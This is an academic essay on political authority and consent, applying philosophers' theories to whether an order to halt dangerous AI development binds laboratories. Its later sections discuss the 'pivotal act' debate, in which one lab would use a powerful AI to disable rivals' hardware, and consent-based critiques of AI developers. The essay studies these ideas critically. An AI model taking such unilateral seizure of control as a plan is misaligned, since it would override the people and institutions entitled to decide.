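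McBride also points out that Raz took the expert to be telling the client which pension fund to choose if he is going to invest in one. To tell him to invest at all, the expert would need to know much more about his life. An order to halt AI development raises the same difficulty. A specialist may know that a training run is dangerous without knowing what medicines or scientific discoveries the world will lose if it is stopped. A 5 percent chance of extinction would outweigh nearly any such loss, so the specialist could ignore most of them. If the chance were one in a billion, the specialist would also need to know a great deal about the benefits.

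Raz's reply gives too little attention to people who know what they should do but fail to do it. A director might believe the actor's warning and still continue the run under pressure from investors. An order to stop could then help, even though the director and the actor have the same information. Star and Delmas describe a man who hires a life coach to improve his discipline, and they think her order to get up at seven binds him. They even suspect that an alarm clock can have authority. But they mean authority in a weaker sense than the halt requires, since if the man disobeyed they would criticize him for imprudence and not necessarily blame him for breaking a duty. In the same sense, they think a stranger who shouts to someone on thin ice has authority, though the person ought to listen mainly because the ice is breaking.

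The coach's authority may depend partly on consent, because the man hired her. Star and Delmas compare her with a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about someone and now tells that person how to change their life. Most people would deny that the stranger has authority. A consent theorist would explain this by the missing contract, while Star and Delmas explain it by the lack of good grounds for trust. Their explanation seems incomplete, because most people would still feel free to refuse even if the stranger proved that the information was accurate. Raz's independence condition explains this better, because people should usually decide for themselves how to improve their own lives. Whether to risk everyone else's life is not that kind of decision, so Raz can deny the stranger's authority without denying the actor's.

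Darwall's examples of the financial expert and the alarm clock concern what people have reason to do for their own good. According to Star and Delmas, Darwall thinks Raz's thesis is plausible only if the reasons it helps people follow already involve accountability to others. A laboratory's reason not to kill strangers does involve such accountability, because anyone it endangers can demand that it stop. So a halt lacks the feature that makes Darwall's examples persuasive. He could still object that the actor, like anyone else, may demand only that the laboratory do the duty it already has, whereas Raz's account, as Raz said in reply, was about the power to impose new duties.

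### Chefs, teachers and lone actors

Hershovitz (2011), in *The Role of Authority*, argues that authority has no single characteristic purpose, and that being able to serve a purpose is not enough to give someone authority. He thinks philosophers should look instead at the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent. Justifying a chef's authority requires justifying the practice that includes chefs. Marmor (2010) similarly thinks that an institution or practice gives an authority its power, and that people's obligation to comply depends on their reasons to participate in it.

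Suppose a famous chef dining at a restaurant walks into the kitchen and starts giving orders. The cooks might make better food by following them, but they work for somebody else, and it is hard to believe they have a duty to obey the visitor. Hershovitz's approach explains this easily. Raz could explain it too, because a kitchen with two people giving orders would probably produce worse meals, even if one of them were brilliant.

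This objection is strongest against the lone actor. A national regulator has a role in an existing practice, and a treaty could create one for an international inspector, but a company that seizes control of the world's chips has no role that would make its orders binding on its competitors. The accident suggests that a prior role isn't always necessary, since the woman who directed the rescuers had none. Hershovitz could reply that taking charge in an emergency is a familiar practice. But if such an informal practice is enough, the lone actor might fit it too. The defender of the halt would then have to show that AI development is more like a roadside accident than a busy kitchen.

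### A limit that no expert could have discovered

The critics have the stronger argument when they object that being a good guide confers no right to command. Raz agreed with them about the financial expert, and the restriction he adopted to explain that case rules out authority that rests on expert opinion alone. But the objection doesn't defeat his theory where an order gives people a common plan for fulfilling duties they already have. An order to halt AI development can do this even if the actor issuing it knows no more about AI than the laboratories do.

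Suppose researchers agree that training becomes dangerous somewhere between 1 and 100 units of computation, but nobody knows where. Twenty laboratories could each choose a reasonable limit within that range. The danger to everyone would then depend largely on the highest limit chosen, and competition would push the other laboratories to raise theirs. If the actor sets the limit at ten, it gives all twenty laboratories the same number, even though it hasn't discovered that ten is correct. None of them could have found that shared number by studying its own system or asking an expert. A laboratory that wants to use twenty units, and believes that is safe, is much like the driver who would rather help with the injured than stop the traffic.

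A complete stop could be binding for a similar reason if most laboratories would stop provided that all the others did, but none could risk stopping first. Wolff would let the dissenting laboratory judge for itself, like his passenger on the sinking ship, whether its refusal would cause the rest to resume. But the others will stop only if they can count on it to stay stopped, and they can't if it reconsiders every time its tests look encouraging. The laboratory would therefore do better to treat the order as settled.

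Darwall's concern about accountability remains, because someone has to be entitled to complain if the laboratory disobeys. If the driver abandons the road and a car hits the injured, they are entitled to complain. The woman in charge can blame the driver on their behalf, but the driver has not violated her rights. Similarly, a laboratory that broke the limit would have to answer to the people it endangered. The actor could also blame the laboratory, but only in the way that any of those people could.

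## Arguments from emergency, 1996 to 2013: a duty to obey or only permission to use force

In Raz's roadside example, rescuers had to follow directions they had never agreed to follow. Several philosophers have tried to extend cases like this to whole states, and if they succeed, consent theorists are wrong about at least some orders. But an emergency may only permit people to use force, without giving anyone a duty to obey. In that case, the actor enforcing the halt could shut down a dissenting laboratory but could not accuse it of disobedience if it started again somewhere else.

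### Taking a car to save a life

Christopher Heath Wellman argued in 1996 that states may coerce people in order to rescue others. He returned to the argument in 2005 in *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, where he and Simmons defended opposite answers to that question.

In *Samaritanism and the Duty to Obey the Law*, his half of the book, Wellman recalls being baffled by a "Taxation is slavery!" bumper sticker when he was about ten, because he was looking forward to paying taxes and sharing the credit for the roads. As an adult, he found the comparison surprisingly hard to answer. States coerce people who never consented, and the benefits don't excuse this, any more than managing someone's savings well would excuse an investment company for taking them over.

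Wellman's own answer relies on benefits to other people. Suppose Amy will die unless Beth drives her to a hospital, and the only car belongs to Cathy. Wellman thinks Beth may take it without Cathy's consent. More generally, people may coerce someone when this is the only way to provide others with something very important and the burden on the person coerced is not unreasonable. Wellman thinks coercion by states meets this condition because life without states would be so dangerous. Even well-meaning people would end up fighting, since they would sincerely disagree about what justice required. Similarly, twenty laboratories acting on different but sincere judgments about safety can create a danger even if none of them is greedy or reckless.

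Wellman's principle permits more than Nozick's right to stop risky activities, because Cathy is not endangering Amy. An actor could use it against people who are no danger to anyone, for instance by making a power company disconnect the laboratory. But both of Wellman's conditions limit what the actor may do. If the laboratory would stop after a phone call, the actor may not force the power company to disconnect it. If the same line supplies a hospital, cutting it would probably harm the patients too much.

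In *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, Klosko discusses a case of Wellman's that is closer to a halt. A group needs a bus to escape from danger, and Alice, Beth and Carolyn each have part of one. A mechanic is permitted to take their parts to assemble it. If each part is essential, one refusal would strand everybody, just as one laboratory could defeat the purpose of a halt by continuing its work, whereas a state can usually survive one person's disobedience.

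So far, this gives nobody a duty to obey. In the chapter *Doing One's Fair Share*, Wellman accepts that justifying coercion does not refute philosophical anarchism. He argues that danger to others can require people to help as well as permit coercion, so Cathy ought to lend her car. Saving everyone from a lawless world is, he adds, a shared job, and each person's fair share is to obey the law. Wellman denies that people may do their share by giving money to Oxfam instead, because the rescue works only if people generally follow the same rules, and those who choose their own way of helping take a freedom that others have to do without. A laboratory that secretly trained models during a halt and gave its profits to safety research would be taking the same freedom.

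Simmons replied that duties of rescue suit sudden emergencies, when someone can save a particular person. He argued that protecting a country from lawlessness is a permanent task, more like relieving poverty, and that people normally have a good deal of choice about how they contribute to such tasks. Lefkowitz (2007), in *Simmons' Critique of Natural Duty Approaches*, agrees that Wellman's argument has faults but does not accept all of Simmons' criticisms.

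This reply is weak against an order to stop one training run, which is a particular danger that particular people can end this week, but stronger against a halt that lasts for decades. Even in a real rescue, Cathy's duty is only to lend her car, and she could ignore Beth if Beth also told her to have it repainted.

### Refusing the flight attendant

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund tries to show that people can be under an authority they have refused, if it was wrong to refuse. Consent sometimes has no effect, as when someone agrees to become a slave, so he asks why a refusal should always have an effect, however bad the reasons for it.

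Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. Estlund argues roughly as follows.

1. Joe would be wrong to refuse to accept the flight attendant's authority.
2. When it is wrong to refuse someone's authority, the refusal has no effect.
3. When a refusal has no effect, the person is in the same position as if they had consented.
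4. If Joe had consented, he would be under her authority.
5. So Joe is under her authority, whether he consents or not.

Estlund calls this normative consent. A consent theorist has to say that Joe may have other duties but escaped the duty to obey by behaving badly. Estlund finds that hard to believe. It also doesn't matter if nobody asked Joe to consent. A refusal would have had no effect, so not having the chance to refuse can't free him either.

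Step 2 is the weakest. Some refusals are binding even when they are wrong. If someone has borrowed a friend's car several times and then meanly refuses to lend their own, the friend still may not take it. But a roommate who never lets anyone play music eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund admits he doesn't know exactly what separates these cases. He suggests that authority is less like the car case, because it gives people duties without permitting anyone to interfere with their bodies or property.

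His suggestion strangely implies that the laboratory might have a duty to obey a halt order even though the actor had no right to enforce it. Estlund accepts that this combination is possible. He uses "legitimacy" for permission to enforce orders, which is weaker than the moral right to impose duties. Wellman's first step had the opposite result, that Beth may take the car although Cathy need not obey her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think a duty to obey the law depends on permission to enforce it, because without enforcement, law-abiding people have no assurance that others won't take advantage of them. Nineteen laboratories that had stopped could complain that they lacked the same assurance if nobody was entitled to stop the twentieth.

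Estlund also has to show that Joe must do more than follow a good leader. Suppose the flight attendant orders Joe to fetch bandages, and Joe correctly believes that it would be wiser to find fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should still fetch the bandages, unless the stakes are especially high. If Estlund is right, Joe's duty comes from her order, because the best plan for helping the passengers would have been to find water first.

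The exception for high stakes could matter for a halt. Wrongly stopping a safe system usually causes delay and lost profits, which a laboratory might have to accept, as Joe accepts fetching the bandages. But if the system would have cured a common cancer, the mistake could lead to millions of deaths, and Estlund's example gives much less support to a duty to obey.

### Who may give the orders

The flight attendant has training that everyone on the plane can recognize, but few emergencies have such an obvious leader. Estlund imagines a community without courts, Prejuria, and describes two systems for deciding whom to punish, neither of which has any legal basis. In one version, the church fathers meet weekly and announce whom people should punish. In another, some citizens invent a system in which six randomly chosen people hear the case for and against the accused.

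Estlund thinks the citizens of Prejuria would be wrong to reject the juries, because no reasonable person could doubt that juries do better than no system. The church fathers might be even better judges, but they are all men of one religion and people could reasonably doubt their judgment, so refusing their authority would not be wrong.

A company that acted alone to close its competitors' data centers would look a lot like the church fathers. Even if it were right about the danger, others could reasonably suspect it of protecting its own position. A panel with some randomly chosen members that heard evidence from laboratories and their critics would be closer to a jury. Estlund's theory therefore supports a halt by public procedure much better than a pivotal act.

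He also assumes that when an adequate public system acquits someone, private punishment is wrong even if the person is guilty. By analogy, if a competent regulator had cleared the laboratory's system after a hearing, a rival that disagreed should not wreck it. But punishment concerns something that has already happened. If the rival had strong new evidence that the system would kill everyone tomorrow, the regulator's decision would hardly settle whether the rival may wreck it.

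### Whether the order explains the duty

Some critics think the idea of consent is unnecessary here. The passengers' injuries make it wrong for Joe to refuse, and perhaps they also put him under the flight attendant's authority, regardless of the consent he ought to have given. Estlund replies in a later chapter, *Normative Consent and Authority*, that an explanation can itself have an explanation. The injuries explain why refusing is wrong, which in turn explains why Joe is under authority.

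Whether refusing would be wrong also helps to separate tasks that can place people under authority from tasks that are merely valuable. Estlund points out that if one religion is true, a temple to its god might be enormously valuable, but people would have no duty to obey a believer who ordered them to help build it. An order to help build an AI system that would make everyone rich seems similar. People could refuse to work on it without doing wrong, but a refusal to stop endangering others would be harder to defend.

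Maring (2017), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, raises a more serious objection. Philosophers should not use authority to explain a duty when something less controversial explains it equally well. Suppose a crowd can survive an emergency only by acting together, and only George "Foghorn" Wilson has a loud enough voice for everyone to hear. The people in the crowd have to do what he shouts because his plan will save them and nobody else can be heard, not because he has a special right to command.

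Maring thinks the flight attendant is just like Foghorn. If Joe's disobedience would set a bad example and cause chaos, he should fetch the bandages to prevent that. If it would do no harm, he should look for water, which would help the injured more. Her authority doesn't explain what he should do in either case. Maring contrasts this with an imaginary country, Consentia, whose citizens have all agreed to obey the law. A reckless driver there does two things wrong, endangering people and ignoring a law that the driver gave authority by agreeing to obey it.

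Maring also rejects the reply that people should obey because obedience usually works out well. Sailors have no reason to follow a nautical almanac when it is wrong, even if it is right 99 percent of the time. That is true, but sailors who can't tell which entries are wrong still have to follow them all. Similarly, people at the dissenting laboratory may be right that their system is safe, but they have only a 95 percent chance of being right, so even on Maring's view they have an excellent reason to do as the order requires.

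Wellman's appeal to fairness also holds up better for laboratories than for ordinary citizens. Maring argues that if everyone could disobey a law without causing harm, a person who disobeys it takes no freedom that others can't have too. But laboratories can't all have the freedom to continue whenever they are 95 percent sure their systems are safe, because if twenty of them used it, there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one dangerous mistake. They could all safely have a freedom limited to cases where their systems really are safe, but they can't tell for certain which cases those are.

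The disagreement is therefore fairly narrow and concerns a laboratory that knows its system is safe and that nobody will copy its disobedience. Maring and Wolff think it is permitted to continue, while Estlund thinks that people sometimes have to obey orders they know to be slightly wrong. This case is hard to judge confidently, partly because no real laboratory is likely to know so much.

### Counting only duties to other people

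Jonathan Quong revised Raz's theory in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). Raz's test counts all sorts of reasons, including reasons to look after one's own health or money, while Quong's counts only duties of justice, which people owe to each other. On Quong's version, someone can have authority over other people if those people would fulfill these duties better by treating that person's directives as binding than by trying to fulfill them on their own.

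This answers Darwall's example of the financial expert, however much she knows. Her client has no duty to anyone to choose the best pension fund, so helping him choose one can't give her authority over him. But the dissenting laboratory has a duty to billions of people not to kill them.

Suppose the laboratory has 2,000 staff, and its training run has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. The expected deaths are 100 staff and about 400 million other people. Quong's version excludes the risk that the staff choose to impose on themselves, but this barely weakens the case for a halt.

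Suppose a different laboratory runs an experiment in a sealed building, with a 5 percent chance of killing the 2,000 people inside. They all understand the risk and have volunteered, and the experiment can't hurt anybody else. On Raz's original version, the staff have a weighty reason to stay alive, and the actor might help them act on it. Raz could still appeal to his independence condition, but he would then have to compare the value of choosing with the value of surviving, and that comparison may have no answer. Quong does not need to make the comparison, because if the volunteers owe nobody a duty to stay out of danger, his test does not apply to an order that protects them from themselves.

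Real cases would be more complicated, since some volunteers have young children and a director might press junior staff to take part. The staff would then have duties to other people that an order could help them fulfill. An order to halt would fail Quong's test, but might pass Raz's, if its only purpose was to save the laboratories from wasting money on a race.

Quong's version leaves at least one objection to premise 4 of the service argument. A neighbor might know exactly how someone could best repay a debt owed to another person, but the neighbor still doesn't seem to be in charge of the repayments. Replacing reasons with duties explains why the laboratory may not do as it likes, but does not fully explain why the actor, rather than the people in danger, may tell it what to do.

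### Bailing water at gunpoint

Michael Huemer thinks an emergency can justify force without creating authority. In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), he imagines a lifeboat that will sink unless the passengers bail out water. They refuse, and someone with a gun makes them do it. Huemer thinks this is permissible, but the permission covers only what will keep the boat afloat. If the person with the gun then demanded the passengers' jewelry for a worthy charity, the passengers could rightly refuse.

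So the permission depends on the order's content, whereas authority is content-independent. It also depends on whether the plan is good, because nobody may force passengers to pour water into the boat. The person with the gun needs no special status, since anyone else on board with a gun and an equally good plan would have had the same permission.

On this view, an actor may force a dangerous laboratory to stop training but may not use the emergency to justify taking its customers or censoring its staff. Even forcing the laboratory to stop might be wrong if it would only drive training underground, where it would be more dangerous.

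Unlike Nozick's principles, the lifeboat example permits conscription, since the passengers have to work. If humanity could survive only with the help of a few hundred engineers, the example suggests that it would be permissible to force them to do safety research. Justifying that would require a much greater and more certain danger than justifying an order to switch off a data center, because the engineers might be endangering nobody.

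Huemer's passengers may well have a duty to bail, since people will drown if they don't, but they had that duty before anyone drew a gun. Likewise, the laboratory's duty to stop exists before anyone uses force to impose a halt. This makes Huemer's position close to Simmons's, although Huemer gives more attention to what force may accomplish.

Many philosophers share Huemer's skepticism about a general duty to obey. A 2014 post on the philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians quotes his judgment that this is "probably the dominant view." The post adds that most political philosophers think some governments can be legitimate, although none has authority over more than a tiny part of its population. "Legitimate" here must mean only that a government is permitted to coerce. The popularity of this skepticism about ordinary laws doesn't settle what people should do in a lifeboat, but it means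 a defender of the halt can't take a duty to obey for granted.

### Legitimacy without a duty to obey

Arthur Applbaum proposed something between Huemer's permission and Estlund's authority. According to Zhu's *Legitimacy as a Mere Moral Power?* (2012), Applbaum thinks a legitimate ruler has the power to change what people may do to each other, but this need not include the power to impose a moral duty to obey. The law can create an "institutional duty," which officials may enforce, without necessarily creating a moral one. Applbaum worries that if legitimacy included a duty to obey by definition, nobody could ever justify civil disobedience against a legitimate state.

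If a legitimate government orders a halt, a chip supplier might be free to break its contract with a dissenting laboratory, and officials might be free to seize the chips. The laboratory would lose complaints it could otherwise have made against both. Huemer's passenger with a gun can't change by decree what people may do or complain about in this way. But the laboratory might still be morally free to keep training, perhaps openly and in protest, so long as it did not resist enforcement and punishment in certain ways, such as by bribing inspectors.

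Zhu makes two good objections to Applbaum's claim that legitimacy is only a power. First, Applbaum adds permission to enforce the law and a duty not to resist, so he is describing several things at once. Second, legitimacy can include a duty to obey without ruling out civil disobedience, because other considerations can outweigh a duty. People who promise to meet a friend for lunch have a duty to turn up, but they should break the promise to take someone to the hospital. Similarly, a laboratory could have a duty to obey the halt and still be right to disobey in an extreme case.

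Zhu's second objection removes Applbaum's main reason for leaving the duty to obey out of the definition of legitimacy, but it doesn't show that a halt would create such a duty. Applbaum could still be right that a government may be entitled to enforce a halt on a laboratory that does no wrong by defying it.

### Four hundred million expected deaths

A 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. If a laboratory accepts these figures and can remove the danger by stopping, it has a reason to stop that no ordinary commercial benefit could outweigh.

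Suppose the laboratory accepts the figures on Monday and the actor orders it to stop on Tuesday. The laboratory's reason to stop is enormous on Monday and equally strong on Tuesday. If the risk had been 50 percent, the expected deaths would have been 4 billion on both days. Higher stakes strengthen the reason to stop, but they don't add a separate reason to obey the order.

If the laboratory learns from the order that the actor's experts put the risk at 6 percent, and believes them, its estimate of expected deaths rises to 480 million. But a letter with the same estimate and no order would have raised it just as much.

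An order can also change what will happen if somebody disobeys it. Estlund imagines a dictator's spoiled child who tells a minister to leave the palace. If the dictator will attack the population unless the minister goes, the minister has to go. But Estlund denies that the child has authority, because the reason to leave is the danger to the population, not the child's command. Likewise, an actor that orders a halt does not have authority over a laboratory that obeys only to keep other laboratories from restarting.

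The danger also gives the laboratory no reason to obey unrelated demands. If the actor demands the laboratory's customer list, for example, handing it over prevents no deaths, so the 400 million is no reason to comply.

The size of the danger affects what force the actor may use. Wellman allows coercion only if it does not place an unreasonable burden on the person coerced, and a burden that would be unreasonable to impose to save one life may be reasonable to save millions. So the size of the danger supports permission to use force more directly than it supports a duty to obey.

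An order adds more when there are several acceptable ways to reduce the danger. The laboratories discussed earlier need a common limit somewhere between 1 and 100 units of computation. If the total risk is 5 percent when they choose separate limits and 1 percent when they all keep to the same reasonable one, a common limit prevents 320 million expected deaths, whichever reasonable number the actor chooses.

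Here the order determines what the laboratories must do, although it doesn't increase the danger. Maring would say that anyone with a loud enough voice could have done the same. Raz would answer that a practical authority exists to give people a common rule that they have a duty to follow. They agree that the laboratories should keep to the actor's limit, and we can't use arithmetic to determine which of them has described the duty correctly.

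### Five orders

The five theories differ more clearly when they are applied to different orders. Suppose an actor judges the risks better than most laboratories and follows a fair public procedure. It gives five different orders to a laboratory that has never consented to its authority. Does the laboratory have a duty to obey each order because the actor gave it? None of the five philosophers discussed these orders, so "stated" marks a verdict that follows directly from a general claim the philosopher made, and "inferred" marks one that needs further assumptions.

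| Order | Wolff | Simmons | Raz | Estlund | Huemer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop this run | No (stated) | No; the duty to stop comes from the danger (inferred) | Yes if the order lets laboratories stop together, no if it only reports expert opinion (inferred) | Yes, if refusing direction would be wrong (inferred) | No, but force is permissible (inferred) |
| Admit inspectors | No (stated) | Only if the laboratory can't otherwise avoid endangering people (inferred) | Yes, if inspections let laboratories rely on each other (inferred) | Yes, but this may not permit forced entry (inferred) | No, but force is permissible if nothing milder would work (inferred) |
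| Follow a safety limit that could reasonably have been set elsewhere | No, though avoiding confusion may be a reason to comply (stated) | Only if the laboratory can't otherwise avoid endangering people (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No, though other laboratories' compliance may be a reason to follow it (inferred) |
| Stop a project that is in fact safe | No (stated) | No, though apparent danger may be a reason to stop (inferred) | Yes, unless the laboratory is the better judge or perhaps if the mistake is clear (inferred) | Yes, if the mistake is modest (inferred) | No; force is permissible only if the evidence suggests danger (inferred) |
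| Obey all later rules for ten years | No (stated) | No, without consent (stated) | No; only rules that pass his test bind (stated) | Probably not (inferred) | No (stated) |

All five would want a laboratory to stop a run that it knew had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. They disagree about the first order only because they disagree about whether the actor's command adds a duty. This disagreement hardly matters in practice for a laboratory that accepts the evidence.

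The order to admit inspectors is different, because the laboratory had no earlier duty to let them into its building. It may not need inspectors to stop training, but the other laboratories can't see that it has stopped, and they may restart if they suspect that it hasn't. On Raz's theory, the order could help all of them act on their duty by making their compliance visible. Simmons would ask whether the laboratory could give the same assurance another way, such as by selling its chips. If it could, it would have a choice that Raz's theory might not give it.

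Estlund and Huemer could reach different conclusions about the same order. Estlund could say that the laboratory is wrong to refuse the inspectors entry but that they still need its permission to come in, just as the friend still needs permission to take the car. Huemer could say that the inspectors may break the lock even though the laboratory has no duty to obey them. An actor that wants both willing cooperation and the right to force its way in would have to defend each separately.

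The safe project is the hardest case for those who think the order binds. If the laboratory's staff can't prove that the system is safe, they face the same evidence as everyone else, and most of the theories give them some reason to stop. If they can prove it and the actor ignores the proof, Huemer's theory no longer permits the actor to use force. Estlund's duty to obey might still hold if the order caused only a short delay, but probably not if it let thousands of patients die. Raz's theory would no longer support the order if the laboratory had become the better judge of whether its run should continue.

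None of the five would accept the last order as it stands. Viehoff notes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that most theorists think no existing state has authority over all its subjects on every issue, so some people have no duty to obey some of its laws. If the laboratory freely promised to obey for ten years, that would satisfy Simmons, within limits. Without the promise, the actor would have to justify its authority over each new issue. A halt might give it authority over the size of training runs in the first year but not over which political opinions AI models may express in the eighth.

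## Consent in the argument over halting AI, 2022 to 2026

Most of the philosophers discussed so far were writing about states, but in 2022 some people who feared AI were arguing about whether the first laboratory to build a powerful enough system should use it to stop all the others. Consent came up only briefly in that dispute. Later writers gave it much more weight, mostly in complaints against the companies that develop AI.

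### Whether one laboratory should stop the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do, will kill everyone. Its case for a pivotal act is roughly as follows.

1. Chips that can train AI are everywhere and methods keep improving. Two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to.
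2. If the leading groups all hold back, they only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole world.
3. If the first group builds only a weak, safe system, a later group can still build a dangerous one.
4. So while few groups have AGI, one of them has to use it to do something big enough to stop the rest.
5. No system weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could do anything that big.

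Yudkowsky's usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that laboratories use to train AI. He said he did not advocate this and had picked it to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be.

Yudkowsky never mentions anyone's permission in his argument. He wrote that he would accept an AGI that did the job with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That could mean nearly 500 million expected deaths, or more, among people who had never agreed to the risk. He thought the risk acceptable because he expected almost everyone to die otherwise.

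Andrew Critch had argued against such plans two months earlier, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that the world could not let unsafe projects continue. But he denied that the first group to build AGI should shut down the others by force. He argued that it could instead demonstrate its systems' capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could then help regulate the technology. Yudkowsky's side was much more pessimistic about persuading governments, and one commenter on Critch's post thought this was the main disagreement.

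### Critch's reasons

Most of Critch's reasons concern consequences. A laboratory that planned to sabotage its competitors would struggle to work with anyone else, and its own staff would come to distrust each other. Once it had a powerful system, the laboratory would be under pressure to use it quickly. Competitors who learned of the plan would fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks.

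Consent comes up mainly in a change Critch made to his wording. He had written about "legitimate" global regulation, and a commenter objected that the word conflated several different complaints, such as that a product doesn't work and that a regulator hasn't approved it. Critch agreed and changed the phrase to regulation by "a broader base of consensual actors." In another reply, someone who appears to be Critch mentions a trade-off between doing the most good alone and preserving "consent norms." Critch also disliked the idea of invading other people's property, though he said this was because it would be risky and frightening.

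Critch's worries about racing, fear and rash decisions would mostly disappear if a laboratory kept its plan perfectly secret, had a loyal and careful staff, and could disable every competitor's chips without hurting anybody. Only an objection based on consent or property would remain, because the competitors would still not have agreed to lose their chips. Critch doesn't seem to think that objection is decisive. He wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for instance to stop an irresponsible country from developing AGI unsafely, and that country would hardly have consented. He mainly objected to AI laboratories doing the planning.

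Critch's second post, *Pivotal Outcomes and Pivotal Processes*, described a world in which several states and companies each built part of a network that could shut down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments what violence its builders would inflict on countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. Even if a hundred governments agreed to build the network, they would still be imposing it on any government that refused. Critch could answer that any of the hundred could refuse to do its part if the others abused the network, whereas nobody could check a lone laboratory this way. That is a real advantage, though it would protect the participating governments more than those that refused to join.

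Another critic, commenting on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, complained that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that they were worse than the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch appears to have replied that the intention to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone acts, but neither of them was arguing about consent.

The idea came back after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. *We should think about the pivotal act again* objects that earlier versions focused too much on hardware and too little on people and power structures, since people could replace chips that had been burned. A single act would therefore not be enough. Whoever carried it out would have to keep people from rebuilding, either by force or by getting most of them to accept the halt.

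### The taxi driver who asks

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, used consent to criticize the developers. He imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. The car reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift, and the annoyed driver asks whether they should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of a crash that would kill all four people in the car, and the passenger politely says no.

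Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver. The driver's risk is known, whereas nobody can reliably estimate the risk of releasing a new AI model. The benefits of GPT-5 would be far greater than five minutes saved, but the possible loss was eight billion lives instead of four. And the driver at least asked, while Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives might be at risk.

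Humanity's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't refute Häggström's argument. A driver who jumps the bridge without asking the passengers wrongs them every time, even though 99 out of 100 jumps end safely.

Asking matters because the passengers can say no. If two of them wanted to jump and the third refused, the driver still ought to wait. Each passenger therefore has a veto, which is easy to accept when using it delays the others by five minutes.

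### One in a million, and 2 percent

Some risks are too small to require permission. Häggström says he would not object to a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance that GPT-5 would end civilization, because crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. He then considers a one in a million chance, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and calls that "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

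Häggström does not conclude that a one-in-a-million risk is always wrong. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can give strange results, and philosophers still disagree about when to trust this calculation. Counting future generations makes the results stranger. With a conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, the same risk means 10 billion expected deaths. Häggström has some sympathy for this reasoning but considers it an impractical detour when AI may kill people who are alive now.

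The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter," the highest probability of extinction from AI that the person would accept for its benefits. Aaronson put his own at 2 percent, or 160 million expected deaths among people now alive. He argued that AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces. Häggström did not give his own Faust parameter, but he judged the actual risk to be well into double digits and far above what he could accept.

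He also warned against applying such a threshold to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below one half. Someone who accepts a total risk of 2 percent has to divide it among all the models that any company will ever release.

The Faust parameter also raises a problem about consent, because people differ in how much risk they would accept. Suppose one person would accept a 2 percent risk, a second would accept 0.1 percent and a third would accept none. Majority rule would set the limit at 0.1 percent, while requiring all three to agree would set it at zero. With eight billion people, a rule of unanimous consent would set the limit at whatever level the most cautious person would accept.

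### Eight billion vetoes

Häggström takes this worry about informed consent from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In medicine, patients can avoid a treatment by refusing it. A large engineering project affects everyone nearby, so one person can avoid it only if it doesn't go ahead. Giving everyone a veto would in effect forbid projects that affect many people, and Häggström thinks technological progress would stop. But Hansson held that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out."

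Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit AI. He still thinks companies need the collective consent of the population, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he wrote that nothing like this existed. In his view, companies would need public consent even if they could prove that nobody would die, because if their plans succeeded, AI would still disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society.

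Collective consent is much easier to get than eight billion individual agreements, but it justifies less. If 60 percent of voters accepted a serious risk of extinction, the other 40 percent would face it too. An American election would also leave out about 96 percent of the people in danger. Democratic approval seems better suited to changes in work and education, which societies normally settle by voting, than to accepting a substantial chance of killing everyone.

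A veto for each person could also block either dangerous training or a halt to it. One cautious person could stop all dangerous training if laboratories needed everyone's consent before endangering them, while one bold laboratory could keep training if a halt needed every laboratory's consent. These vetoes conflict, so anyone who appeals to consent has to explain whose refusal comes first.

### Why the two refusals may not be equal

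A defender of the halt can say that risking other people's lives requires their consent, but forbidding the risk doesn't require the risk-taker's. Häggström does not set out this argument in full, but it fits his example. The driver needs the passengers' permission to jump, but they can refuse without the driver's.

1. It is wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people who have not consented to it.
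2. A laboratory that continues a dangerous training run imposes such a risk on everyone, and not everyone has consented.
3. So the laboratory is acting wrongly.
4. People may stop someone from wronging others in this way without that person's consent.
5. So a halt doesn't need the laboratory's consent.

Consent theorists can accept every step of the argument, since Simmons and Nozick both allow people to stop serious threats. The conclusion is that others may stop the laboratory, which leaves open whether the laboratory must obey them.

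Step 1 needs limits, or it would restore everyone's veto. Drivers, airlines and power stations impose small risks on people who never agreed to them. Societies tolerate these risks partly because they are small and partly because nearly everyone benefits from being allowed to impose similar ones. The second reason is weaker for AI, because very few people will ever run a frontier laboratory. Most would gain nothing from a general permission to do so, though they might gain a great deal from the products.

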